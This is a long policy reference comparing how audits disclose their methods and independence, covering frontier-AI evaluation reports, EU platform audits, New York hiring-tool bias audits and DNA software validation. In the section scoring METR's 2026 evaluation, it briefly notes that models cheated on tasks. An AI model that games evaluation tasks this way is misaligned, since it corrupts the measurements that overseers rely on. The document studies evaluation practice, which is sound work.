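These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. The average scores for Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. A model card scored lowest and a long technical paper highest, so the type of document probably explains much of the difference. An outsider who reads only the model card gets much less context.

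### Outside evaluators and developers

Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators: three from METR, three from the UK's AISI (two of them joint reports with its US counterpart) and one from Apollo Research. Developers wrote the other 13. The averages in this table were calculated for this reference from the scores that Staufer and colleagues published for each report.

| Audit card item | Outside evaluators (7 reports) | Developers (13 reports) |
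|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| Assumptions | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Limitations | 1.71 | 1.08 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| What they evaluated | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Integrity | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Review and communication | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| **Average** | **0.97** | **0.80** |

Outside evaluators were better than developers at justifying their choices and admitting limitations, and slightly worse at describing their own staff. All seven of their reports, which came from three organisations, scored zero on integrity. With so few reports, small differences don't mean much, but the integrity result is harder to dismiss because it was the same in every report.

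The zeros also went to outside evaluations, where the information would be most useful. Readers of a developer's own report already know who employs the testers, but readers of an outside evaluation need to be told who paid for it and whether the developer could have stopped its publication. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, so it could have improved its score by saying so, which would also have made it look more independent.

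Three developer documents, two from Google and one from Cohere, scored 1 on integrity. Even these tended to describe the contracts of people hired to provide a human comparison rather than the terms of the main evaluation team. The sample may therefore contain no clear account of the evaluators' own terms.

### Chemical and biological tests in three system cards

The audit card gives method only one score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined method in much more detail by applying the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have written them to fit it.

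For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three discussed the results and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. They also sent their scores to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were also measuring developers against their own view of good practice.

At least one of the developers met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or partly for at least one test, and eight of these fully. None of them met the other seven at all. Individual tests usually did much worse than this combined total:

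| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended version of ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to every test.

Much of the information missing from one developer's report was of a kind that another developer had published. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two developers included. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve their reports with little effort by copying each other's reporting practices. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions in a test, are already in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

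Leaving out experts' scores can change how a reader understands a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other papers, the model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, so that comparison is only approximate. Even so, a model that performs about as well as experts is a more serious concern than one that only improves on earlier models.

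OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have hidden a difference between the models. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published, but it could have warned readers of this possibility, as it did when it changed ProtocolQA.

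None of the reports included a sample question. This matters most for private tests, such as the set of 33 questions about biological weapons in the Claude Opus 4 report. Without an example, readers cannot tell whether a high score means the model can recall facts or can plan an attack. Developers could have published a sample question with any dangerous details blacked out.

The reports also lacked a full account of elicitation and a clear statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results, so a reader could not work out what would have happened if, say, the model had crossed three of eight thresholds.

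Reed and colleagues deliberately chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or had written too little about these tests to allow a useful comparison. The results therefore probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was, though reporting may have improved since.

### More than 100,000 scores

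*Evaluation Cards* used a much larger sample, a database that held 101,843 results in 2026. Most of these are scores from leaderboards and developers' announcements, and a typical entry gives only the number and a few settings. An evaluator such as METR, by contrast, may write dozens of pages about one model.

The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%, and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. The researchers also looked for the evaluation plan and limits in the results of agent tests, and found neither in any of them.

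Developers did worse than outside evaluators on this measure. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs where the database had results from both, developers reported none of the basic settings needed to repeat the work, while outside evaluators reported 16.6% of them on average.

Documentation of the benchmarks themselves also looks poor. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that the researchers wanted, such as its purpose and known limitations. This figure probably understates the quality of the documentation. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatic summary for the software to draw on. For the rest, a field may be blank because nobody had run the summarising software, even if the benchmark's authors had published the information. Other fields were blank because they were new. For example, no benchmark had an entry for whether it was still maintained, which relies on voluntary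 disclosure.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. Where several parties had reported, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of pairs. But among the 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric, 94 (52%) exceeded the threshold. The 52% figure is the better guide to whether organisations agree, though it comes from a tiny part of the database.

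Because almost nobody publishes the settings, readers often cannot tell whether such a difference comes from the method or from a mistake.

Developers were the only source for about 15% of results on agent benchmarks and 13% on general benchmarks, compared with less than 1% on safety benchmarks. Outsiders are therefore more likely to check safety scores than the scores developers use to show how capable their agents are, though both matter for judging risk.

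### Has reporting got worse?

In an appendix on the state of outside assessment, Brundage and colleagues write that "by some analyses, reporting quality has declined over time". The sentence appears in a passage about third-party audits, but neither of the two studies it cites measures the quality of third-party audit reports.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual rating of AI companies, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering subjects from the sources of their training data to their policies on whistleblowers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The index changed a great deal between the two editions, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that developers became less open.

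Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. The researchers made several of them stricter. For instance, a company used to get a point for any clear description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI joined the index, and all three scored below the average.

How the researchers collected information may have had an even larger effect. In 2023 they used only what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Those reports disclosed new information on an average of almost 17 indicators per company, and the overall average score rose to 58. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, so the researchers had to search for information about the other six. Part of the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025 therefore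 reflects how many companies took part. Refusing to take part is a loss of transparency, but it does not show that the companies' ordinary reports got worse.

Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of new entrants. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Anthropic and Mistral had stopped submitting reports, which may explain some of their losses, but the other four had not. The stricter indicators would have lowered scores even if the companies had disclosed as much as before.

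Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies that Wan and colleagues have rated every year, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Stricter scoring alone should lower every company's score without moving the top two to the bottom, although the new topics could have favored some companies.

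Most of the index has nothing to do with evaluation. The indicators that do are more useful here as a picture of 2025 than as a trend:

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of its abilities, published at release | 12 |
| Tests of its risks, published at release | 4 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards worked | 3 |
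| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of abilities | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of risks | 1 |
| How much the test questions overlapped with the training data | 0 |

Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, among others, did not name their outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without saying who carried them out. An unnamed evaluator has no reputation at stake, and readers cannot ask it whether the developer's summary is fair.

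Reuel and colleagues conducted the other study cited for the decline. Besides interviewing developers, they scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources published later, mostly by third parties. They gave each one 0 to 3 points for its level of detail on each of seven social impacts.

The evidence of a decline is strongest for environmental costs. Developers' average score on that topic was above 2 in some quarters of 2021 and 2022 but 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Some companies also report less detail than they used to. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests thoroughly for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest model.

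The average across all seven topics has moved less steadily. It fell from 0.69 in early 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third. Between those last two quarters, the score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Each quarter has a different mix of companies, and the last has only 11 models, so the recovery and the fall just before it could be due to which companies released models in those quarters.

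Reuel and colleagues looked at reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, the best-known outside evaluators, but left the reports out of the dataset because they concerned subjects such as biological security. Their study therefore supports the narrower claim that developers have become less open about some social impacts, especially environmental ones, and provides no evidence about these evaluators' reports.

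Reed and colleagues had the opposite impression, that model reports have become more detailed over time, but they did not measure it. The 20 reports in the audit card study suggest no clear trend. The ten that Staufer and colleagues list first average 0.87 and the ten they list last average 0.86, by this reference's own calculation. So few reports from so many organisations could easily hide a change. A better test would score each evaluator's 2024 and 2026 reports with the same criteria, without telling the scorers each report's year.

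### Why the surveys disagree about method

Some of the surveys seem to contradict each other, mainly because the researchers set very different standards for what counts as disclosure. Every report in the audit card study got at least 1 point for explaining how the evaluators carried out their tests, yet 96.5% of the combinations in the *Evaluation Cards* database lack a basic setting.

| Survey | What it covers | What earns credit |
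|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, 2023 to early 2025 | Minimal information on an item earns half the points |
| Reed and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks in three developers' reports, spring 2025 | A criterion's full list of minimum details earns partial credit |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Scores for 5,816 models, mostly from public databases, 2026 | Each setting is either in the record or missing |
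| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 2025 | A specific disclosure earns one point, with no partial credit |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 developers' reports and 248 later sources, up to 2025 | More detail on a social impact earns up to 3 points |

If Larkfield, the invented evaluator, writes two clear paragraphs about its hacking tasks, harness and scoring but leaves out the temperature, it would probably get 1 or 2 points for method on the audit card. The *Evaluation Cards* software would flag the result as impossible to repeat exactly. Both judgements would be right, because a buyer would have enough information to know roughly what Larkfield did, but a researcher would not have enough to rerun the test.

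Disclosure also depends on the type of document. A leaderboard has room for little more than a score, so a database full of leaderboard entries will have more gaps than a sample of long reports. But Reed and colleagues found that even detailed reports did not fully describe elicitation, so short formats do not explain all of the gaps.

Three of the surveys allow a comparison between developers and outsiders, and in all three the outsiders disclose more. The difference is modest in the audit card study (0.97 for outsiders against 0.80 for developers) and appears much larger in the study of social impacts (2.64 out of 3 against 0.77). Much of the larger gap may come from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They found third-party papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so almost every paper covered its topic in detail, while a developer's report got a zero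 for every topic it left out. The 180 direct comparisons in the *Evaluation Cards* database are fairer because both sides had tested the same model on the same benchmark.

Only Staufer and colleagues scored whether reports disclose the evaluators' pay, contracts and conflicts of interest. Wan and colleagues gave a point for naming outside evaluators but none for describing the terms they worked under. The finding that outside evaluators leave out this information therefore rests on one team's reading of seven reports, all from before mid-2025. Brundage and colleagues describe confidential contracts, which is consistent with that finding.

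### Scoring a 2026 evaluation

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the first section, shows how such a report can do better. The scores below are our own reading, on the same 0-to-2 scale. They are minimums because they count only the disclosures described in that section.

| Audit card item | Minimum score | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 1 | Why it relied on benchmark scores and long-term trends instead of its usual measurement |
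| Assumptions | 1 | How the estimated time horizon depends on whether cheating counts as failure, counts as success or is left out |
| Limitations | 2 | That none of the three estimates was robust, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" |
| What they evaluated | 1 | The final model and a "railfree" version, and whether the model could make fully automated AI research possible |
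| How they evaluated it | 1 | The harness, the measure and the treatment of cheating |
| Access and resources | 1 | Access to both versions and the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire |
| Integrity | 1 | A non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information |
| Review and communication | 1 | That OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the text, and that METR changed no conclusions |

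The remaining item concerns the evaluators' expertise and background. Even if this report scored zero on that item, its average would be 1.00. Staufer and colleagues gave METR's three earlier reports scores between 0.78 and 0.89, but a different reader might have scored this one differently, so the small increase means little.

The score for integrity is more informative, because all three earlier METR reports scored zero. Mentioning the non-disclosure agreement might have been enough to earn the point, but METR also explained what the agreement allowed OpenAI to do, which helps readers interpret the absence of bad news. For full marks, the report would also need to cover how OpenAI chose METR, any payments or free usage, and any personal ties between the two organisations.

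One report is too little evidence to conclude that outside evaluators in general have improved. METR is among the most open of them, and an evaluator with a stricter contract might not be allowed to reveal that the developer can block its conclusions.

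## What legally required and standards-based audits disclose

Evaluators of frontier models have few binding rules about what to report, while auditors of social media platforms, hiring tools and forensic DNA software have more. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a yearly audit, New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and a technical standard sets out how US crime laboratories should check software that interprets DNA. Many of the resulting reports seem to follow the rules but give little evidence of how well the systems work.

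### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on the largest online platforms and search engines, such as YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that each provider must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it has met those duties. The auditor's report goes to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action, and the provider publishes a version without confidential material.

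The platform chooses and pays its auditor, but Article 37 of the Act limits whom it can choose. The auditor must have no conflict of interest, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It may not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. The report must include documents attesting that the auditor meets these requirements. The 2025 audit of Google Play has an appendix for these documents (Google, 2025). Outside evaluators' reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025 contained nothing comparable.

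The Commission's detailed rules include a template for the report. The accounting firm KPMG (2025), itself a DSA auditor, found that first-round reports generally shared a structure, describing the scope and procedures and then giving the tests and a conclusion for each article of the Act. A conclusion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and an auditor who cannot reach one issues a disclaimer. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and a time frame, and the platform responds in a separate implementation report, such as the one Google publishes.

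The rules are much vaguer about testing. Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the Commission decides case by case how much is enough. The Act also leaves important terms undefined, so platforms and auditors have written their own benchmarks.

### What the platforms' auditors tested

The researchers behind *Beyond the Checkbox* compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. They looked at how the auditors had checked three duties that depend on algorithms:

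| Duty | YouTube (audited by EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a figure | Accepted the age that users state | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
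| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that advertisers were responsible by contract for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

The audits followed ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard that BABL AI recommends for AI. Under this standard, auditors inspect records or code, watch procedures, question staff, get confirmation from outsiders and repeat procedures themselves. These methods work well for a system such as a company's payment approvals, which should work the same way until somebody changes it. But a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from its users, so a check on one day is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

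YouTube's auditors came closest to testing an algorithm's behaviour, but they did not report how much the recommendations changed. The check on Facebook and Instagram showed only that users could find the option. The advertising checks had a similar gap. An advertiser that cannot select people with diabetes might still reach many of them by targeting an interest in low-sugar recipes, and neither a list of permitted categories nor a keyword filter would reveal this.

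KPMG was open about what it could not establish and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. The other platforms' auditors had comparable difficulties but gave positive conclusions. A reader who compared only the conclusions might think TikTok's controls were worse, when its auditor may just have been more candid.

The researchers would add tests with simulated users. One set of accounts could pose as 14- to 17-year-olds and another as 18- to 25-year-olds with the same interests. Each would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the younger accounts saw about as many personalised ads as the older ones, the platform would probably be profiling minors. Such tests can also catch a platform's false statements. In an earlier study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

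The researchers themselves criticize this method, partly because simulated users behave unlike real ones and other teams have had trouble replicating the results. The method also cannot check a platform's staffing, security or governance, so it would only supplement the existing audits.

### The second round

Platforms published a second round of audits in late 2025. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts negative opinions for 19 of the 23 services in scope, compared with 18 of 19 a year earlier. KPMG (2026) reports much better results, with positive opinions rising from 72% to 79% and negative ones falling from 11% to 6%. KPMG seems to have counted conclusions on individual duties, whereas Gjorgjiev counts a service as negative even if it fails only one duty among dozens. According to KPMG, content moderation duties received the most negative opinions.

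The improvement could mean that platforms followed their auditors' recommendations, but it could also reflect the new services included in the second round or more lenient auditors at some platforms. X changed auditors after the first round, in which FTI Consulting had criticised it more than other auditors criticised their clients, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X hired BDO instead of working on FTI's recommendations. A company can have good reasons to change auditors, and the change does not show that BDO was lenient. But the Act's ban on fees that depend on the result does not stop a platform from replacing an auditor whose results it dislikes.

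Auditors also interpret the law differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how the auditors of eight platforms checked whether influencers could label paid content. The auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, yet found all eight platforms compliant.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that traditional audit firms might standardise this work and weaken more ambitious methods through subcontracting and tight deadlines. The four reports in *Beyond the Checkbox* are consistent with the warning about methods, but they do not show whether subcontracting or deadlines were the cause.

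### New York City's impact ratio

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must get a bias audit every year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and notify applicants that they use the tool. The auditor must be independent and have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but does not need a certificate or accreditation.

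For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool advances, then compares it with the share for the most successful group:

> impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 120 men and 90 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 27 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

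Some tools give candidates a score instead. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But the 20 highest scores could all belong to men, and an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would then interview no women.

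The audits cover sex and race or ethnicity but not age or disability. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The two can have considerably different effects if recruiters often overrule the tool.

### What employers posted

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. Their paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants.

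The others may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Employers make that judgement themselves, so two companies could use the same tool and only one might need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

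The posted results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the law's fines of up to $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed a posted audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

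*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier finding, since an audit counts toward the 53% even if only one of its many ratios is low.

The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random number generator, which can't be used to measure how a tool treats people. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer may post an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

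In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, but the auditor has left out another 100 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 0.45 if none of them advanced (45 ÷ 200, or 22.5%, against 50% for men) and 1.45 if all of them did.

Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that such an extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number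 of applicants in each group.

### What the auditors said

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners and experts during the law's first months. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as an auditor. Some employers had a different department do the audit and called it independent. Some practitioners thought they could both audit a client and advise it on reducing bias, while others avoided the title of auditor because they wanted to give advice.

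The employer has to get the audit, but the company that sells the tool often holds the data and may not want to share them. One auditor described taking a "very hard stance" with a vendor to get enough data, and said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed people's race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. A reader who saw only the resulting table of ratios could not detect any of this.

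The interviewees also saw some benefits. One said the law had prompted clients to document their AI systems and given other employees a basis for discussing them. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, which helped run the study, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong system of outside audits that made hiring fairer.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies they examined, while the city had found one. These were not proven violations,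 but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It had relied on complaints from applicants, who seldom know that a tool has screened them. The city has since promised improvements, according to *NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits.

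### Audits of DNA software

DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10,000 means the result is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if someone else did. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

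Each US laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, and ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, describes how. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits. They are not third-party audits, because each laboratory is checking software it wants to use, and some reports suggest that the developers did part or all of the work. The standard requires laboratories to keep records but not to publish them. Jin and colleagues found only five reports in the one central public collection they knew of. All five were on STRmix and came from four laboratories, although 91 US laboratories use the program.

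They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and searched each report for any passage that could satisfy each requirement. On this generous reading, all five reports could pass. The standard does not state its aims explicitly, so they inferred them from its wording and an accompanying factsheet. They found large gaps between the reports and those aims.

One gap concerned the number of people in a mixture, which analysts have to estimate in real cases and enter into the software. Two of the laboratories ran their main tests with the true number instead. When New York City's laboratory used analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software wrongly excluded some of the real contributors. Tests with the true number therefore probably make the software look more reliable than it is in casework.

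The laboratories also did not say clearly in advance how many errors they would accept. In some of Maryland's tests, the software missed up to 16% of the real contributors and wrongly pointed to up to 1.3% of non-contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". A 1.3% false positive rate might be tolerable if investigators use the result only as a lead, but alarming if it is the main evidence at a trial. Because the laboratory had not set a limit, the report does not show what result would have counted as a failure.

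The tests are mainly meant to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. Some federal courts have rejected results from samples outside the range that a laboratory had tested. Yet none of the four laboratories ruled out any type of sample because of the errors it found. Colorado's report, for instance, advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like those that had produced false negatives. A judge who sees only that a laboratory followed the standard could assume that it had set firmer limits. At least one court has counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

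The study does not show that STRmix is unreliable. It covers five reports, three of them older than the standard, and only Maryland's claims to follow it. An official assessor might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they have valuable experience but also a stake in the debate. The study's strongest finding is that the standard's wording would allow a laboratory to comply without showing that the software is reliable in casework.

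### How a narrow measure becomes the whole audit

The auditors often answered a narrower question than the one people care about. To judge whether a hiring tool discriminates, they calculated a ratio; to judge whether users can control what a platform recommends, they confirmed that a setting existed; and to judge whether DNA software gives the right answer, they tested it with information that analysts would not have. The rules gave them little reason to do more, and the client had little reason to pay for further work that might reveal a problem.

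Both precise and vague rules can have this effect. Local Law 144 specifies a measure, so many auditors calculate only that. ASB 018 requires laboratories to "consider" what happens when an analyst enters the wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can comply by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It can meet a separate accuracy requirement by using the right number throughout. It would then have met both requirements without measuring how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong answer.

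More specific rules will therefore help only if they specify the right things. Jin and colleagues propose that laboratories state beforehand which samples they expect to analyse and what performance they would accept, so the standard would not have to set the same error rate for everyone. Similarly, New York could require ratios based on the cut-off score an employer uses, and the Commission could ask auditors to report how much recommendations change when a user switches off profiling.

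Auditors can choose to cover more than the law requires. BABL AI's criteria for Local Law 144, for example, also cover a company's risk assessment and who is responsible for bias. But an employer that needs only the legal minimum can hire a cheaper auditor. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software from their audit firm, Eticas, that adapts its broader bias-testing method to the law's requirements. Such software could make compliance cheaper and calculations more consistent, but it cannot by itself make the required measure more informative.

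### The case for publishing weak audits

Even a poor audit can be useful if it is public. Researchers could compare how auditors interpreted the same duty on eight platforms because all the reports were available. Publication also showed that X had replaced a critical auditor and that some New York employers had relied on invented data. But most laboratories' reports on the DNA software are missing from the public collection, so nobody can tell whether the five are typical.

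Public audits also give lawmakers evidence for improving the rules. In *Auditing Work*, one practitioner compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but improves the later ones. Supporters of imperfect audits could reasonably argue that a stricter law might never have passed, and that nobody would then have learned about this one's flaws.

The argument is weaker if companies can choose whether to publish. In New York, the employers with the worst results have the most reason to withhold them, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. A weak audit can also do harm if people mistake it for a strong one, as a job applicant might after reading that a tool had "passed". Publication is most useful when the same companies have to publish every year and a regulator knows which ones they are. The DSA does this better than Local Law 144,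 because the Commission designates the platforms that need audits.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing their 116 audits, partly because New York has no central collection. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see what had changed. The researchers recommend a public archive, permanent copies and a format that software can read. These measures would cost little compared with the audits themselves, and would let people check the audits without a research team.

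### What the public versions leave out

A missing detail in a public report does not prove that the auditor skipped the work. YouTube's auditors, for example, may have measured how accurately the platform identifies minors and put the figure in a confidential annex. *Beyond the Checkbox* covers only the public versions, so its findings about missing methods describe what the auditors disclosed. The Commission may have much better evidence than the public reports contain.

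Readers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a test took place as described. X (2025) published an 86-page report with an appendix on the nature, timing and results of its auditor's tests. This gives critics more to question than a bare conclusion would, but they cannot repeat the tests without the same access. In New York, employers need only publish a summary, so readers cannot check whether the auditor left out inconvenient applicants. Some of the DNA reports plot results on a chart without giving the exact figures, so outsiders cannot check how large the errors were.

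Auditors could reduce this uncertainty without revealing secrets by listing every test they ran, marking those whose details are confidential, and giving the number of cases in each. For YouTube, they could write a sentence such as "we checked 2,000 accounts of known age, and the error rate is in the confidential annex", so that readers would know the measurement exists and whom to ask for it.

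## Case reports of individual assessments

Readers of a public audit of a platform or a hiring tool often cannot tell whether a detail is missing because the work was not done. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, it had the right to say where evidence was missing and whether that evidence mattered. The resulting documents let readers follow the assessment from invitation to publication.

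### Anthropic invites METR

Anthropic wanted METR to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The answer also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

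METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of three Anthropic risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. In the last of these, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Evaluators often worry that they won't be invited back after a critical report, but three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

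Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data, but as usual took no payment. It had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it did not need Anthropic's money.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees over that period, or roughly six months' work for one person.

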